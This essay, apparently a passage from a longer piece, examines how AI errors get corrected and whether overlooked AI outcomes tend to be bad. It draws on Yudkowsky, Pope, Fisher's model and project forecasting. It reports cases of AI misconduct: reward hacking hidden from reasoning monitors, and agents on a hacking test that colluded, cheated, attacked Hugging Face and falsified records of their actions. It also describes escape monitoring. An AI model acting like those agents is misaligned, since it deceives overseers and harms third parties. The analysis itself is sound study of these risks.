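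For some errors, the delay is now close to zero. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In the drift model, this means removing nearly all of an error instead of a fifth of it, but only for errors of a known type. Claude Haiku 4.5 fit neither pattern when it wrote to the police, because it had been given internet access on purpose and wasn't trying to escape.

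### When the signal improves and the behaviour gets worse

A fast correction can do harm if it acts on the wrong signal. Google found an example in one of its own small training runs, which wasn't part of any production model. The scoring took account of the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. Google's researchers used the run to estimate how such pressure affects reward hacking, in which a model scores well by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

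Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

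Anyone who judged this run by the model's written reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the 26 per cent means a rise in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Each round of training made the remaining problem harder to see, and so harder to correct in the next round.

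Google's researchers noticed because they had a second measure, the solutions themselves, that didn't depend on what the model wrote about them. The run was small, so the mistake did little harm, and other developers can learn from it. A second measure won't always be available, though. Developers can fairly easily check whether a program cheated on a coding task, but checking whether advice to a government served the public is much harder.

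### Deadlines for reporting

Two US states have passed laws that set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Prompt reports help other developers look for the same fault and give officials a chance to act when a company would prefer not to.

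The laws do less about undiscovered errors, because both deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. In the Philadelphia case, 72 days passed before Anthropic found the tip and another 11 before it published its report, so even the stricter deadline could have shortened only those 11 days. The tip probably wouldn't have counted anyway, since California defines critical incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A duty to search test logs at regular intervals would shorten the time to discovery. It would also cover minor errors, which are small enough for people to recover and learn from.

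## Whether the outcomes nobody considered are mostly bad

Institutions can correct an error only after somebody notices it, so it matters whether unexpected developments are usually bad. Even if most possible outcomes are bad, most of the ones that forecasters overlooked might not be. Yudkowsky's remark about rockets is the best-known attempt to show that the overlooked outcomes are mostly bad too.

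### The rocket remark

In a 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless*, the hosts asked Yudkowsky whether a good outcome was possible. According to the *Full Transcript*, he answered that it would look like him being wrong. He compared AI developers to people who write a new operating system while doubting that computer security is hard, and who have effectively no chance of making it secure. He said he was certainly wrong about something, but that a good outcome would require him to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. People building their first rocket can expect to be wrong about something, he said, but it would be surprising if the mistake "causes the rocket to go twice as high on half the fuel".

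The reasoning is that a plan relies on many things being true at once. If one of them is false, the plan usually loses something it needed and rarely gains an unexpected benefit.

The comparison leaves out mistakes that make little difference. The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, counted 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital launch attempts of 48 rocket families. The designers of the 25 successful rockets were surely wrong about some things too, but engineers build in spare strength and test parts on the ground, and many of these rockets descended from missiles that had already flown. A failure rate of 44 per cent is far below near-certain failure, though Yudkowsky could reply that AI developers take less care and that such a rate would be appalling for a machine that might kill everyone.

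### Whose mistake it is

Pope replies in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that Yudkowsky is more like an outside critic who has given several reasons why the rocket can't fly than the engineer who expects it to. If the engineer is wrong about something, the rocket's chances go down, but if the critic is wrong, they go up. Pope mostly accepts the argument if Yudkowsky meant the mistakes of people who think alignment is easy, because an optimist who discovers an error should become more worried.

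Pope can think of only one case in which a pessimist should become more pessimistic after finding a mistake. Someone might start by putting the chance of survival at one in a million, then raise it to one in 10,000 after collecting a lot of encouraging evidence. An error in that evidence should lower their estimate again. He sees no sign that Yudkowsky reasons this way.

Some arithmetic supports Pope, up to a point. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 95 per cent. The forecaster also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that all of their main arguments are sound, in which case disaster would be 99 per cent likely. The chance of disaster if at least one argument fails, *x*, then has to satisfy

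0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × *x* = 0.95,

which makes it about 86 per cent. Finding a flaw lowers the estimate. But Yudkowsky said he was *certainly* wrong about something, and someone who is already sure of that should have allowed for it. Only the discovery of a particular error can then change the estimate, and the direction depends on the error.

Even an unbiased pessimist can expect most surprises to be bad news. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 99 per cent can raise that estimate by only one percentage point but can lower it by 99. If 98 surprises in 100 raise the estimate to 99.5 per cent, the other two must lower it to 74.5 per cent on average. Otherwise, the forecaster should have started with a different estimate. By the same calculation, an optimist who starts at 1 per cent can expect most surprises to be slightly reassuring and a few to be alarming. So Yudkowsky may be right to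 expect mostly bad news, while Pope is right that a pessimist's biggest changes of mind should be toward hope.

### Overlooked solutions

A LessWrong commenter on Pope's essay explained how a forecaster could end up too pessimistic. Suppose you judge how hard it is to build a spacecraft by listing the problems and looking for a solution to each. You might notice that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship but not that somebody could invent a new heat-resistant tile, and so you would think the spacecraft was harder to build than it is.

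Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's point was narrower, that people rarely solve a technical problem by accident. It would be surprising if Thomas Edison had picked tungsten for his light bulbs without thinking hard about filaments, and the change to tungsten took decades. The commenter accepted that outsiders often overestimate how hard something is, but wished Yudkowsky had explained whether the expertise that matters here is in making AI capable or in making it do what people want.

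The two commenters can both be right, because an outcome that someone is deliberately working toward can still be missing from every forecaster's list. Whoever invents the tile does it on purpose, but it still surprises the forecaster.

Yudkowsky himself believes that simple solutions exist. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines a textbook from 100 years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work, and thinks that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea is the ReLU, a function that units in a neural network can apply to their inputs. It returns the input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Early networks mostly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, instead.

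The choice of rule matters because training passes a correction signal backward through the network, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of its rule. A sigmoid's slope is never more than one quarter, so ten layers of sigmoids shrink the signal by a factor of about a million or more, unless the connections between layers strengthen it. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for any positive input, so it passes the signal on unchanged. The ReLU rule takes one line to write down, but researchers needed decades to discover it, test it and adopt it widely.

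Yudkowsky doubts that people will find enough ideas like this before the first dangerous system arrives. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says people can hope for a "miracle" that violates some part of his model and try to prepare for it without knowing what it will be.

Pope cites generative adversarial networks, a way of training image generators. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked in less than 24 hours, while Yudkowsky had assumed they did not work on the first try. Pope adds that experts in learning theory were wrong to expect very large networks to overfit. These are good reasons to distrust confident pessimism about machine learning. But both examples concern what AI can do, and it is less clear how much they apply to controlling its goals.

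Large construction projects provide a more systematic test, because planners write down their forecasts. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85 per cent of the bamboo it depended on flowered and died. The managers found other supplies and began research on faster-growing bamboo, and the mill survived.

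In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's principle on more and better data and rejected it. The average project cost more than its planners had expected and delivered less. This is probably the best evidence for the rocket remark, but it compares results with the planners' forecasts, and planners who want approval have a reason to make a project look cheap. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote that for civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". When forecasts are that optimistic, most surprises will be disappointing. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a forecaster who already expects extinction, because that forecast is pessimistic. A project can also fall short of its forecast and still be useful, like a bridge that costs twice its budget.

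### How far away the target is

A model from evolutionary biology shows how much the starting point matters. In 1930 Ronald Fisher described an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each trait. Another point, the target, is the best possible combination of traits. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction. As Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, explain, if the organism starts at a distance *d* from the target and *n* is large, the mutation brings it nearer with a probability of about

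1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets.

The formula comes from the geometry of a triangle. If the step makes an angle θ with the straight line to the target, the square of the new distance is *d*² + *r*² − 2*dr* cos θ. This is smaller than *d*² only if cos θ is greater than *r*/(2*d*). In many dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the line, so cos θ is usually close to zero. Its distribution is roughly normal, with standard deviation 1/√*n*, which gives the formula.

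With 100 dimensions, the results are:

| Distance to the target | Chance that a step of length 1 brings you nearer | Chance that a step of length 0.1 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10 million | 31% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 5 | 16% | 46% |
| 10 | 31% | 48% |
| 50 | 46% | 49.6% |

The first figure is approximate, and an exact calculation gives about 5 in 100 million. Either way, large changes nearly always hurt something that is close to ideal. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* makes the same point about organisms near peak fitness.

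A rocket design that engineers have nearly perfected belongs in the top row. Yudkowsky's view of AI belongs near the bottom, because he thinks developers are far from a good result. In this model, a random change to their plans would be almost as likely to help as to hurt. Someone who thinks developers have nearly succeeded has more reason to fear a surprise of the same size.

Even a helpful step covers very little of the distance to the target. At a distance of 50, the average helpful step shortens the distance by less than 0.08, and the average step overall increases it by about 0.01. After 10,000 random steps, an organism that started 50 away would typically be about 112 away. If something kept the helpful steps and undid the others, the organism would get within 5 of the target after roughly 1,700 tries. Progress would then slow sharply, because so few steps of length 1 still help.

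The meaning of "bad" therefore matters here too. That 46 per cent of surprises move the world slightly in the right direction is not very reassuring if a bad outcome means extinction, but the direction is what counts if it means a future worse than today's world.

Later biologists refined Fisher's conclusion that evolution works through very small changes. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes how Motoo Kimura showed that very small helpful mutations often die out by chance because their advantage is so small, so medium-sized ones are more likely to drive adaptation. H. Allen Orr found that organisms in Fisher's model typically approach the target through a few large changes and many small ones. He also found that adaptation slows as the number of traits grows, although it slows less if each mutation affects only some of the traits. Similarly,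 an unforeseen AI outcome that changes one industry may disrupt less than one that changes work, politics and war at the same time.

The model has a single target and treats all directions as equally likely, whereas people develop technologies for particular purposes. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) adds that Fisher's approach has had limited practical use because the distance to the optimum is usually unknown. Much of Yudkowsky and Pope's disagreement about AI is over that distance.

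### What forecasters leave off their lists

Forecasters write down the outcomes that are vivid, that they fear or that companies are planning. Many of the outcomes they leave out are dull. Nobody bothers to write a scenario in which offices change their software and people otherwise live much as they do now. Because of this selection, the share of unconsidered outcomes that are bad can be very different from the share of all outcomes that are bad.

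Let *q* be the bad share of all possible developments, weighted by probability. Let *m* be the chance that forecasters miss a bad one, and *k* the chance that they miss any other. The bad share of what they miss is

*qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)*k*).

The share of unconsidered developments that are bad equals *q*, the share of all developments that are bad, only if forecasters miss bad developments and other developments at the same rate. Suppose half of all developments are bad. If forecasters miss 20 per cent of the bad ones and 60 per cent of the rest, a quarter of the unconsidered developments are bad. If the two rates are reversed, three-quarters are bad.

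The outcomes nobody considered may be mostly harmless, because many people who think about AI for a living spend their time looking for dangers. They may have found most of the bad possibilities and ignored thousands of harmless ones. But harms that depend on concealment are hard to foresee, and people tend to imagine disasters like those they know from history or films, so they may have missed many bad outcomes too. Dull outcomes aren't necessarily safe either, because if the present course leads to disaster, as Yudkowsky believes, so do most small variations on it.

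Writing a danger down can also change what happens. In the *Bankless* interview, Yudkowsky recalled that early in the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated that this was incredibly unlikely and went ahead. When people find that a listed danger is real, they can guard against it, so the disasters that still happen will come disproportionately from dangers nobody listed. Even if most disasters are unforeseen, they could still be a very small share of all unforeseen outcomes.

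An opponent affects which overlooked possibilities occur more than anything else does. Pope points out that in computer security, a defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He thinks training is different because nothing in it is looking for ways to defeat a method that works 99 per cent of the time. But he accepts that some users attack finished models, and that a badly misaligned AI would be an opponent. An opponent searches for possibilities that defenders overlooked and picks the ones useful to it. This is a better reason to expect overlooked possibilities to be harmful than the claim that good futures are a narrow target, but it applies only where there is an opponent.

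### A surprise for the worse

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI conducted a search of this kind. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in less than a week. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

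The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra lists five things she got wrong when she joined the investigation. She expected a handful of agents that had escaped separately, thought reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be a misunderstanding, and assumed the agents wanted to steal answers. She didn't expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much effort into falsifying the records of what they had done. She wrote that, compared with known cases of cheating from six months earlier, the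 incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

Cotra's list is unusually good evidence of what an expert had failed to consider, but whether *nobody* had considered the incident depends on how specifically it is described. People had worried for years that AI agents might cheat on tests or break into computers, and one reader of her post said the incident hadn't surprised them. It is much harder to believe that anyone had considered 700 agents attacking another company to learn about a check that didn't exist.

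### A surprise for the better

Language models' grasp of ordinary moral judgement is the best candidate for a pleasant surprise. As Barnett argued, developers got it as a by-product of predicting text. A commenter on *Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Rationality* goes further, saying that today's AIs are much easier to align than anyone could have imagined in the 2000s. The commenter thinks this should have made Yudkowsky more hopeful, but admits it doesn't prove that anyone can align a superintelligence.

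A contributor to the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reads the behaviour of current models differently. The contributor sees the models' habit of pursuing apparent success as evidence against the idea that training makes them care about the facts themselves and not just about how things look. Yudkowsky denies that the models' moral knowledge should surprise anyone, since he always expected a capable AI to understand what people want.

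The two surprises may also have a common source. Cotra writes that the agents pressed one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way", and that they often helped their peers even when this did nothing for their own tasks. They may have learned this behaviour from human text, as models seem to have learned their moral judgement. Most people would admire it in a team of human scientists. But a trait like this is hard to classify as good or bad on its own, because its value depends on what the group is trying to do.

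### Why a list of surprises can't give the bad share

One surprise of each kind might suggest that about half of unconsidered outcomes are bad. A longer list wouldn't necessarily give a better estimate, because people are more likely to record some surprises than others. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI because something had gone wrong, and nobody commissions an investigation when a feared problem fails to appear. Suppose 10 of every 100 unconsidered developments are bad, and people record 80 per cent of the bad ones but only 5 per cent of the rest. The list will then contain eight bad developments for every 4.5 others, so 64 per cent of its entries will be bad.

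Someone who wants good news can make the opposite mistake by picking cases that turned out well. Flyvbjerg accuses Hirschman of choosing his projects this way, which would make rescues like the paper mill's look typical. A list of cases in which AI proved easier than the experts expected is biased in the same way if its author went looking for such cases.

It is also unclear what counts as one surprise. The break-in could count as one or, by Cotra's count, five. Models' moral judgement could count as one surprise or as one for each kind of question they answer well. As with lists of possible outcomes, the proportion of bad surprises depends on how someone divides them, and no division is obviously correct.

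Counting outcomes also gives a small disappointment the same weight as the end of the world. Suppose 1 surprise in 100 kills everybody and the rest are harmless. Any civilisation still alive would have seen only harmless surprises, but a civilisation that meets 100 surprises has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.
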